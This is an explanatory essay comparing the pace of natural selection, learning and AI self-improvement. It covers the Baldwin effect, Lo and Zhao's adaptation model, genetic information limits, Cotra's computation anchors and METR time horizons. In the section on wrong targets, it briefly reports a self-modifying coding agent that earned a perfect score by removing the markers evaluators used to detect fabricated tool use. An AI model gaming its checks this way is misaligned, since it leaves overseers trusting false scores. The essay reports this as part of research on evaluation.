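Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a problem that natural selection can hardly solve on its own. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and one gene with two settings controls each connection. The network helps the organism only if all 20 settings are right, so 19 correct settings are no better than none. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A population of 1,000 trying random combinations would take about 1,050 generations, on average, to produce one organism with the right one.

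The population would then probably lose the combination. When the lucky organism mates, its offspring get some genes from a partner with wrong settings, which usually breaks up the combination. According to Hinton and Nowlan, a perfect organism would have fewer than one perfect child on average, so the combination would not spread even if it arose many times.

Next, they let the organisms learn. Besides the right and wrong versions of each gene, there was now a third that turned the connection into a switch. During its life, an organism tried random settings of its switches and stopped if the whole network was right. Learning didn't change its genes, so its children had to find the settings again.

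Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and gives the details. There are 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 trials each. At the start, half of all genes are switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. No mutations occur. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, which depends on how soon it succeeds:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − trials used) / 1,000

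An organism that succeeds immediately is 20 times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that never succeeds. Organisms with even one wrong gene always fail. For the others, success depends on the number of switches, since each extra switch doubles the number of combinations to search. Averaging the formula over all the possible outcomes gives these values for organisms with no wrong genes:

| Switches | Combinations to search | Average fitness |
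| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 20.0 |

Without learning, every combination of genes but one would have a fitness of 1. With learning, an organism benefits from having a correct gene in place of a switch, even if many switches remain. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. Learning changes which genes are useful, so it can guide evolution even though organisms don't inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

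The process needs a few early successes to get going. Belew estimates that about two of the first 1,000 organisms should succeed, and reports that his simulations agreed. But his formula assumes ten switches per organism, and organisms without a wrong gene average about 13. Allowing for this lowers the expected number of successes to about 0.6, so the first might take a few generations.

Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong genes are gone by about generation 20. By then, the population has produced only about 20,000 organisms, but they may have made as many as 20 million guesses, or 19 times the number of combinations. Learning therefore saves time and energy rather than guesses, because flipping a few switches takes far less of both than producing a new organism. If a generation lasted 25 years and a trial took an hour, an organism could finish all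 1,000 trials in six weeks.

Both the problem and the learning in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation are unrealistic. The simulated organisms guess at random, which Belew regards as a lower limit on what real learning can do, since animals use the results of earlier attempts. But the organisms can also recognise the right network as soon as they have it, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability would have to come before the Baldwin effect could start. They also accept that the effect matters little where natural selection can already reach a good solution easily.

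Cooperation can guide evolution in much the same way. In a simulation by Houghton, organisms cannot learn but meet in groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for every gene, at least one member has the right version. The average organism starts with the right version of six of its 20 genes and quickly reaches 16. Progress then slows, because four organisms with 16 right genes each already succeed 97% of the time.

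### How learning can slow evolution

Learning also weakens selection for the last few right genes. Reducing the number of switches from five to one raises fitness by only 3%, since an organism can find the settings of five switches within a few dozen trials. Houghton reports that about 45% of genes, or nine out of 20, remain switches indefinitely. Weak selection cannot fully explain this, because going from nine switches to eight would still raise fitness by about 30%. The lack of mutation probably matters more. Once every organism has a switch in the same position, the population cannot regain the right gene for that position.

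Learning can slow evolution by hiding genetic differences from selection. Suppose an animal is born with a feeding skill that gives it 10% more offspring. If the others can learn most of the skill, its advantage might fall to 1%, and the inborn skill would then take about ten times as long to spread through the population.

Computer experiments have given mixed results on whether learning speeds up evolution. *Learning and evolution* (Pagliuca, 2023) cites 13 studies in which it did and nine in which it gave no advantage or slowed evolution down. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) found that simulated populations did better with both learning and evolution than with either alone. Pagliuca objects that most of the studies ignore the computation required and use artificial problems.

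In his own experiments, on designing logic circuits and balancing two poles on a moving cart, combining learning with evolution produced better solutions with less computation. His programs passed what they had learned to their offspring, though, so selection could act on learned improvements.

Animals cannot easily put learned skills into their genes, even in principle. An organism would have to work backwards from the skill, through the growth of its brain, to the changes in DNA that would produce it, which Hinton and Nowlan describe as a very hard calculation. A neural network on a computer stores what it has learned as numbers, which developers can simply copy.

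### The cost of poor adaptation

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (draft of 20 November 2026), Lo and Zhao compare selection, inherited learning and deliberate search in a single mathematical model. They calculate how many generations a population needs to adapt after its environment changes.

Imagine a plant that produces some seeds suited to wet years and some suited to dry years, where seeds of the wrong kind die. All the plants have the same weather, so a lineage with only wet-year seeds dies out in the first dry year. If 60% of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one with 60% wet-year seeds. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth a lineage loses by having a different mix:

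growth regret = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Here p is the probability of a wet year and f is the share of wet-year seeds. Growth regret is the loss per generation on a logarithmic scale, and it is zero when f equals p. In information theory, the same formula measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the numerical example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that stays at 0.4 has a growth regret of 0.081, so in a typical generation it grows about 8% less than a lineage that has adapted. Near the best value, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so removing 99% of the regret means closing about 90% of the gap.

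### Selection, learning and search

Each mechanism starts with a population in which one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new optimal way. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the better lineage multiplies. To remove 99% of the regret, that lineage has to grow from 0.01% of the population to about 90%:

generations ≈ ln(9 / 0.0001) / 0.081 ≈ 141

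Here 9 is the final ratio of well-adapted to poorly adapted individuals, and 0.0001 is the initial ratio. Lo and Zhao found an average of 145 generations across 200,000 simulated histories.

Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In the example, each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap. After 22 generations, about 10% of the gap (0.9²²) is left, which corresponds to about 1% of the regret. This works even if nobody starts out with the best behaviour.

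Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate variants of their own behaviour before they learn. An evaluator picks the best variant, and the agent decides how many to try. In the main example, the agent tries one variant per generation, which closes a random share of the gap, between zero and half. Search and learning together typically close about 34% of the gap per generation, and the population needs 6.2 generations on average.

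| Mechanism | Generations to remove 90% of regret | 99% | 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Learning does not always beat selection. Let λ be the share of the gap that learning closes in each generation, and let Δ be the initial regret of the poorly adapted lineage. In the long run, selection multiplies the gap by e^(−Δ) per generation, and learning multiplies it by 1 − λ. Learning is therefore faster when

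λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 7.8%, so a learning rate of 10% is just enough. With a learning rate of 1%, the population needs 223 generations, longer than with selection alone. Selection still operates, but it weakens as the poorly adapted lineage learns and the other lineage loses its advantage. Slow learning delays the spread of an inborn skill in animals in much the same way.

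This condition applies to the long run. Over shorter periods, learning has an advantage because it doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to multiply. A learning rate of about 1.6% would remove 99% of the regret in about 145 generations, which is as long as selection takes.

More variants always speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. On the easiest problems, where one variant might close the whole gap, Lo and Zhao show that the gain from n variants is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The gain is 5.2 for 100 variants and 9.8 for 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in variants less than doubles the gain. If no variant can close more than half the gap, even unlimited variants would take three generations to remove 99% of the regret in the example.

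An agent that has to spend resources on search would therefore limit it. If each variant takes 5% of the resources needed for a round of learning, the agent uses the fewest resources overall by trying nine variants per generation on the easiest problems and five when a variant can close at most half the gap. When a variant can close at most 0.5% of the gap, the agent does best not to search at all.

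### How long a generation lasts

To turn generations into years, suppose that human generations last 25 years and a developer produces a new version of an AI system every four months. The difference in speed between selection among people and agent-directed evolution in AI then has two parts:

generation length: 25 years / 4 months = 75

mechanism: 145 / 6.2 ≈ 23

Together, they make the AI system about 1,750 times as fast. It removes 99% of its regret in about 25 months, while selection among people takes about 3,600 years. The larger factor comes from generation length, which does not depend on how well the system searches. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks would complete 145 generations in 22 days, so blind selection with short enough generations can be much faster than an AI system that directs its own search.

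This comparison also treats people as if they could change only through their genes. If people learned and passed on improvements once per generation, they would need 22 generations, or 550 years. But they also learn from people their own age, and organisations can revise their procedures every year. With one round of learning per year, people would need 22 years, about 11 times as long as the AI system.

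### More search towards the wrong target

All of these mechanisms except natural selection need a way to recognise an improvement. Turing relied on the experimenter's judgement, and Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms can tell when their network is right. In practice, developers judge AI systems by tests and scores that may miss part of what the developers want. Lo and Zhao therefore give the evaluator a wrong target and leave the rest of the agent-directed model unchanged.

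The agent provably approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one. Its regret falls towards zero by the evaluator's measure, but its true regret approaches the loss from behaving in the wrong way. Trying more variants only speeds this up.

Suppose that the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator scores 0.7 highest. An agent that starts at 0.4 improves by both standards until it reaches 0.6. After that, its score keeps rising while its true performance gets worse. Its true regret ends at 0.023, or 28% of its starting value. If the evaluator scored 0.3 highest, true performance would get worse from the start, and the final regret would be 2.4 times its starting value.

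Early checks on real results could be misleading in the first case. With the learning and search rates from the main example, the agent typically moves about 71% of the way to its target in three generations, from 0.4 to about 0.61. If each generation takes four months, a review after one year would find almost perfect behaviour, and the decline would come afterwards.

Selection can eventually correct the population, because it depends on how many offspring individuals actually have, not on the evaluator's score. But if the evaluator rewards 0.7, individuals with the right behaviour gain only about 2.3% per generation on the others. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 400 generations to become the majority. A smaller error takes longer to correct, though it also does less harm. Customers might correct AI systems in a similar way by abandoning a product that works badly, but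 only if someone already offers a better one.

Lo and Zhao mention a self-modifying coding agent that got a perfect score by removing the markers its evaluators used to detect fabricated tool use. They recommend testing improvements against independent measures before keeping or releasing them. They think it may be necessary to slow or suspend self-improvement if AI systems improve faster than people can assess their safety.

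### What the model leaves out

Part of the ranking follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, agent-directed evolution is Lamarckian evolution with an extra step, and every variant in that step moves towards the target. Real changes to a program often make it worse. If only one variant in ten moved towards the target and the evaluator rejected the rest, search with one variant per generation would reduce the time from 22 generations to about 18, rather than to 6.2.

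The model also makes selection unusually slow. It has no mutation and only two lineages, so the population must wait for one rare type to multiply. If one individual in ten had the best behaviour from the start, selection would need about 54 generations instead of 141. In a real population, many genes vary at once, and under the breeder's equation the average value of a trait can start to shift in the first generation.

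Lo and Zhao chose their numbers to illustrate the theorems and did not estimate them from real organisms or AI systems, so the factor of 23 between the mechanisms is not a measurement. It would fall to about 9 if one individual in ten had the best behaviour at the start, and it would also change with a different learning rate. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to extend the model and derive some of the results, and that they reviewed the work themselves. The simulated times are close to those calculated by hand from the model's rules.

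A more basic limitation is that the model describes a population catching up with a fixed optimum, after which it has nothing left to improve. The ability to learn and search stays the same in every generation, so the model omits the feedback in Good's intelligence explosion. Lo and Zhao recognise that such feedback could make adaptation even faster, but leave it for future research.

The theorem about wrong targets depends much less on the numbers. Any process that reliably closes the gap to a target will end up there, whether it closes 1% or 50% of the remaining gap at each step. The rate only determines how long people have to notice that the target is wrong.

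## How much information and computation evolution used

In his lecture *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) compared the pace of evolution with that of culture by counting bits, each of which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He put the useful information in human DNA at about 100 million bits, as much as 50 paperback romances contain. He guessed that a few million bits had changed in the several million years since humans evolved from apes, or about one bit a year. At the time of the lecture, publishers were bringing out 50,000 new books in English every year, which together contained about 100 billion bits.

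Hawking thought most of those books were garbage, but he still estimated that useful information grows millions, if not billions, of times faster in books than in DNA. The amount people take in matters more than the amount published, and he calculated that reading a whole national library at a book a day would take 15,000 years. One person reading at that rate would still take in about 700 million bits a year.

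He concluded that there was no time to wait for evolution to make people more intelligent. In 1996, though, he expected people to rewrite their own DNA, and humans without improved genes to lose out. He also described self-designing machines in the lecture as a form of life that might eventually replace life based on DNA.

### The price of replacing a gene

One bit a year is 25 bits per human generation. Geneticists had argued decades earlier that selection could not add information nearly that fast.

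Haldane worked out a limit of this kind in 1957. When a better variant of a gene replaces an old one, carriers of the old one have to die early or leave fewer offspring. Suppose selection removes a share s of the old type in each generation, and let p be the new type's share of the population. The deaths in one generation are then s × (1 − p) of the population, while p rises by about s × p × (1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p deaths for each unit of increase in p. Adding these up from the starting share p₀ until the new type has taken over gives:

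total deaths ≈ ln(1 / p₀) × population size

The total number of deaths needed for a new variant to replace an old one does not depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection kills more in each generation but finishes sooner. If one individual in 10,000 starts with the new variant, the deaths add up to 9.2 times the population. Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical figure, because animals carry two copies of each gene and a rare variant may do little good in a single copy. If a species loses a tenth of each generation in this way, one replacement takes 300 generations. For humans that is 7,500 years, which leaves time for only about 800 replacements in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

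Eight hundred seems very few for such a large difference, a puzzle geneticists call Haldane's dilemma. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* argues that the dilemma doesn't arise under soft selection. Under hard selection, an animal's own genes determine whether it survives, whatever its competitors are like, whereas under soft selection, animals compete for a fixed number of places. If 200 birds compete for 100 nest sites, 100 of them go without however good they all are, and those same losses can favour better variants of many genes at once.

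The ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East fits this answer better than it fits Haldane's limit. It covers 18,000 years, long enough by his figure for two or three gene variants to replace their alternatives, yet Akbari and colleagues found signs of selection at 479 places in the genome. Most of the variants at those places only became more or less common, so the finding does not directly refute Haldane.

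### From deaths to bits

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura turned Haldane's deaths into bits. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, gives the formula

bits per generation = L / ln 2

where L is the fitness that a population loses while better variants are replacing old ones. Starting from Haldane's one replacement per 300 generations, he calculated a loss of 0.199 and therefore a gain of 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated that animals had gained about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. This is the same figure that Hawking later gave for the useful information in human DNA. But at 0.29 bits per generation, our ancestors would have gained only about 70,000 bits since they separated from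 chimpanzees, far fewer than Hawking's few million.

A simpler argument gives a similar limit. If a couple has N offspring and the population stays the same size, two of the N replace the parents. Selecting those two provides at most log₂(N/2) bits, so four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of this form, which he first derived in 1995. He points out that every trait under selection shares those bits, including traits of the immune system and the rest of the body, so he expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

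Two million years is about 80,000 human generations. Under Worden's limit, selection added fewer than 80,000 bits (ten kilobytes) to the design of the human brain in that time, which is less than 4% of the information in one of Hawking's paperbacks.

### How sex might raise the limit

The physicist David MacKay disputed Worden's result in 1999. He modelled a genome as G letters, each either good or bad, and defined an organism's fitness as its number of good letters. Each generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. If new variants come only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, it gains on the order of √G bits.

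The square root comes from the spread between individuals. With random letters, the number of good ones averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2, exactly like the number of heads in G coin tosses. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so

gain in the first generation ≈ 0.8 × √G / 2 = 0.4 × √G

For a genome of 100 million letters, this adds 4,000 good letters per generation. Without sex, the population would soon consist of near-copies of its best members, and further improvement would have to wait for new mutations. Mixing two parents' genes restores genetic variation, so selection can repeat the gain.

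MacKay counted each extra good letter as one bit, which exaggerates the early gains. After the first generation, the chance that any given letter is good rises from 50% to 50.004%. By the usual formula for comparing two probability distributions, that shift amounts to about half a bit for all 100 million letters together. But nearly every letter becomes good within a few tens of thousands of generations, so the average gain is still thousands of bits per generation.

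Worden considers the model irrelevant to any living species, because the effects of genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs an enzyme at every step, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, and one missing enzyme can reduce the product to zero. Multiplication alone is not enough to defend his limit, since the organisms with the highest product also have the highest sum of logarithms, and selection would choose the same survivors by either measure. His objection is strongest where a single failure ruins everything, as in a new organ, and much weaker for adjustments to an organ that already works. Polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants, do predict part of the variation in traits such as height.

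Yudkowsky once supported a limit of about one bit for mammals too, in the blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. In an addendum, he acknowledged that a short program simulating sexual reproduction did not match his claim. In the simulation, each couple had four children and the fitter half of the children survived.

A more general limit came from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection narrows down the possible outcomes of evolution. If a second population could evolve under identical conditions and end up with a quite different DNA sequence, that sequence contains little information. They proved that

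information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size and C is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally the population's members reproduce. The factor k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 in asexual species.

This limit is N times as high as the early ones, but a population can approach it only if selection on each gene is weak. At the opposite extreme, only carriers of one variant reproduce, so the variant takes over in a single generation and the population gains just one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection leaves each place in the genome almost random, but many places together can hold a lot of information. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 places held 0.088 bits each, and the trait they jointly influenced held 88 bits.

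With a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the formula allows 600 bits per generation. In a million generations, that would fill 10% of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely, since some selection was probably strong and therefore had a high cost, and some later reversed.

Hawking's 25 bits per generation therefore falls between Kimura's 0.29 and this theoretical maximum of 600. Geneticists' estimates of the speed limit differ by a factor of about 2,000, but even 600 bits per generation is only 24 bits a year. Both that rate and Hawking's are tiny compared with the 100 billion bits in new books.

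### Why bits do not measure intelligence

A count of bits does not measure their effect. A billion random letters hold more information than any textbook, but nobody can use them. A small genetic change, by contrast, might enlarge the whole brain by making certain cells in the embryo divide a few more times.

The human genome has about three billion letters, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The Human Genome Project found only about 25,000 protein-coding genes in it, according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. An adult brain has around 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion connections between them, too many for the genome to list. The genome instead specifies how neurons grow and how experience changes their connections, and the child learns the rest. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) distinguishes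 the information stored in genes from the ability of evolved brains to process information.

Humans could have become much more intelligent in two million years even if Worden is right that the genetic difference between an early human brain and a modern one is no more than ten kilobytes. Someone could type a program of that length in a day. The difficulty would be knowing which ten kilobytes to type, and evolution had to test an enormous number of brains to find them.

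### What evolution spent

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated in 2020 how much computation that testing took. She wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system able to transform the economy, and used biology to guess how much computation that training would need. She measured computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

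Her estimate for a human lifetime takes a brain to perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so growing up takes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

For evolution, she added up the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with some 300 neurons, at 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives

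10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

10¹⁶ seconds is only about 320 million years, and neurons have probably existed for about twice that long. That factor of two hardly matters because the estimated number of worms could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

| Process | Estimated computation | In human lifetimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human lifetime to age 32 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 |
| Training of GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 |
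| Training of Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 100,000 trillion |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI systems. Companies rarely publish such numbers, and developers have probably carried out larger training runs since Grok 4. But Cotra's figure for evolution is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the computation used in training runs grew fourfold every year, it would reach Cotra's figure in about 24 years.

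A computation of 10⁴¹ FLOP is not feasible with anything like current hardware. Today's AI chips perform very roughly a trillion operations per joule, so it would take 10²⁹ joules, more than 100 million times the energy the world uses in a year.

Cotra treated evolution's computation as an upper limit for AI, reasoning that engineers should need less than a blind search did. She gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast. She raised the lifetime estimate to about 10²⁸ FLOP, because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, and gave it 5%. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates in between, based on training neural networks comparable to the brain. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. The blog Cold Takes concluded more cautiously from her report that even its most extreme milestones would probably become affordable within this century if the report's trends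 continued.

### Is the figure for evolution really an upper limit?

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the environment, which for nematodes included soil, water, food, predators and other nematodes. Sempere does not know how large the error is, but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude. If simulating the environment took a million times as much computation as the neurons, the total would be about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. A cruder environment might work just as well, but nobody knows how much detail it would need for intelligence to evolve.

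Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised a different problem in 2012. If intelligence evolved on only one in a million of the planets that have animals with neurons, the inhabitants of that planet would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors, just as they would if it evolved on every such planet. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. If intelligence is that rare, a programmer who reran evolution should expect to need about a million attempts, which again brings the total to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

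Hawking similarly cautioned in his lecture that he saw no reason to regard intelligence as inevitable, though he thought life itself probably starts easily because it appeared on Earth within perhaps a fourteenth of the time available. That early start is weaker evidence than it seems, because if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life began early.

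How far this undermines Cotra's limit depends on a dispute in probability theory. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, which counts in favour of intelligence evolving easily. Some philosophers reject this assumption because it favours universes with many observers before any observational evidence is considered.

Shulman and Bostrom found firmer evidence in animals outside the human line. Octopuses and crows solve problems flexibly, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, which lived more than 500 million years ago, had at most a very simple nervous system. Humans could have evolved whether or not octopuses became clever, so the selection effect does not explain octopus intelligence. Evolution therefore probably did not need extraordinary luck to get much of the way to human intelligence. But octopuses and crows have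 not developed language or technology, so they don't show that the last step needed no such luck.

### Do engineers have to repeat evolution?

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of forecasting AI from biology. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in different ways, and he thinks the same is true of computation, so the amount one process used does not determine how much a differently designed process will need.

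Yudkowsky also cited a failed forecast from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. According to *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky explained, with some reluctance, that Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but ignored the computation needed to train one. On this account, the right figure for training falls somewhere between the computation used by evolution, which found good designs by blind chance, and that used in a childhood, when an intelligent brain learns as much as it can from its experience.

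That leaves a range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If training runs grew fourfold a year, they would take 28 years to cross it, so a forecaster who knew only this range could defend almost any date in that period. *Bio Anchors* notes that Moravec's forecast came too early. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's date was too late, because he expected new methods to speed up AI.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gave a reason in 2021 to favor the lower estimates. Evolution developed a learning algorithm, which each human brain runs for a lifetime. Byrnes expects programmers to write the learning algorithm themselves and leave only the learning to the computer. They would not need to simulate evolution, so the computation in a single lifetime would be a better guide to how much they need.

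Engineers write the algorithms that train today's neural networks, which strongly supports Byrnes. Training resembles a childhood less closely, since a large language model is trained on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million. Developers also find their algorithms partly by trial and error, and Byrnes's comparison leaves out the computation for failed experiments. But even if they made a thousand failed runs for every successful one, they would use only a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

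If Byrnes is right, people may get less warning. If AI needs as much computation as evolution used, people can watch training runs grow and see the threshold coming decades ahead. But if it needs only a few hundred lifetimes' worth, the hardware already exists, and the missing part is an idea that a researcher could have at any time.

### How the forecasts have held up

Cotra changed her own forecast quickly. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

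Later data showed that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in the algorithms that use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox of a related model by Tom Davidson. Crox used Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025, along with projections of what AI companies planned to do next, and found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated this growth. Faster growth means that developers reach any given amount of effective compute sooner, but it does not establish how much they need.

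GPT-4 provides a partial test of the unadjusted lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. It used about 20 times that much computation but failed at many tasks that an ordinary adult finds easy. Either the estimate was too low for what a brain does in growing up, or brains use computation more efficiently than GPT-4 did. Cotra's adjusted estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP allowed for the second possibility, and Grok 4 used only a twentieth of that amount.

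Nobody has used close to the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimated for evolution. Language models have learned to write programs and prove theorems with less than a trillionth of that amount, as one would expect if evolution's total is a very generous upper limit on the computation needed. But the comparison favours the models, because the FLOP count for their training leaves out the evolution and culture that produced the text they learned from.

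## How fast machine intelligence has improved since 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, could manage computing tasks that take a skilled person about two seconds. Seven years later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. Both figures are time horizons measured by METR, and the growth rate in the earlier comparison with animals and artefacts comes from the same series. That rate depends a good deal on which years and which version of the test are used.

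### Timing people to measure machines

Most tests of AI cover a narrow range of difficulty. Once AI systems answer nearly everything correctly, researchers move on to a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks and measuring them all by how long human experts took. The easiest set has 66 short software steps that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest has problems on which most experts make some progress when given eight hours.

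METR then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.6. The same curve implies a 20% chance on tasks of 123 hours, or three working weeks, but that is far beyond what METR's tasks can check.

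| Date | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 minutes | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| March 2026 (tested) | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | – |

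The first three rows come from an older version of the test. GPT-5's value predates a March 2026 correction that shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Before the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours.

The estimates become less certain as the horizon grows, because METR has few tasks that take people many hours. In late 2025, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of over 20 hours that it attributed to noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

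A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish them in minutes. It doesn't mean that the AI can do half of what an employee does in a day and a half, because the tasks are mostly software problems with results that METR can check, and many jobs consist of other things. As an older example, Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models scored above people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most work.

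### Seven months, four months or 89 days

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it published an updated test, Time Horizon 1.1, with doubling times for several periods. The last column below shows when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) if it grew at each rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | One working month |
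| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times | April 2028 |
| METR's update, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| METR's update, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | June 2027 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times | May 2027 |
| METR's update, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

Anthropic's figure comes from *When AI builds itself*. The estimates differ mainly because growth sped up. The horizon doubled about every 7.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, every 4.9 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and every 3.4 months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. An average over the whole series therefore understates the recent pace, while an average over two years uses few models and could easily be inaccurate.

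Changing the test also made the trend steeper. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the measured time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes, and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown is expected because of limits on scaling up reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems and strengthen whatever led to success. A company can increase this training tenfold at little extra cost while it uses 1% of the company's computation, but once it uses half, it can grow only as fast as the total computing budget.

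Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, found a similar speed-up in cybersecurity. The length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still.

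### An index that rises in a straight line

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests that other people designed. Its statistical model gives every test a difficulty and every AI system an ability, and predicts scores from the gap between the two. GPT-4 scored 125.8, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about 14 a year between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch dates the speed-up to around April 2024, and the best score has risen at a fairly steady rate since then.

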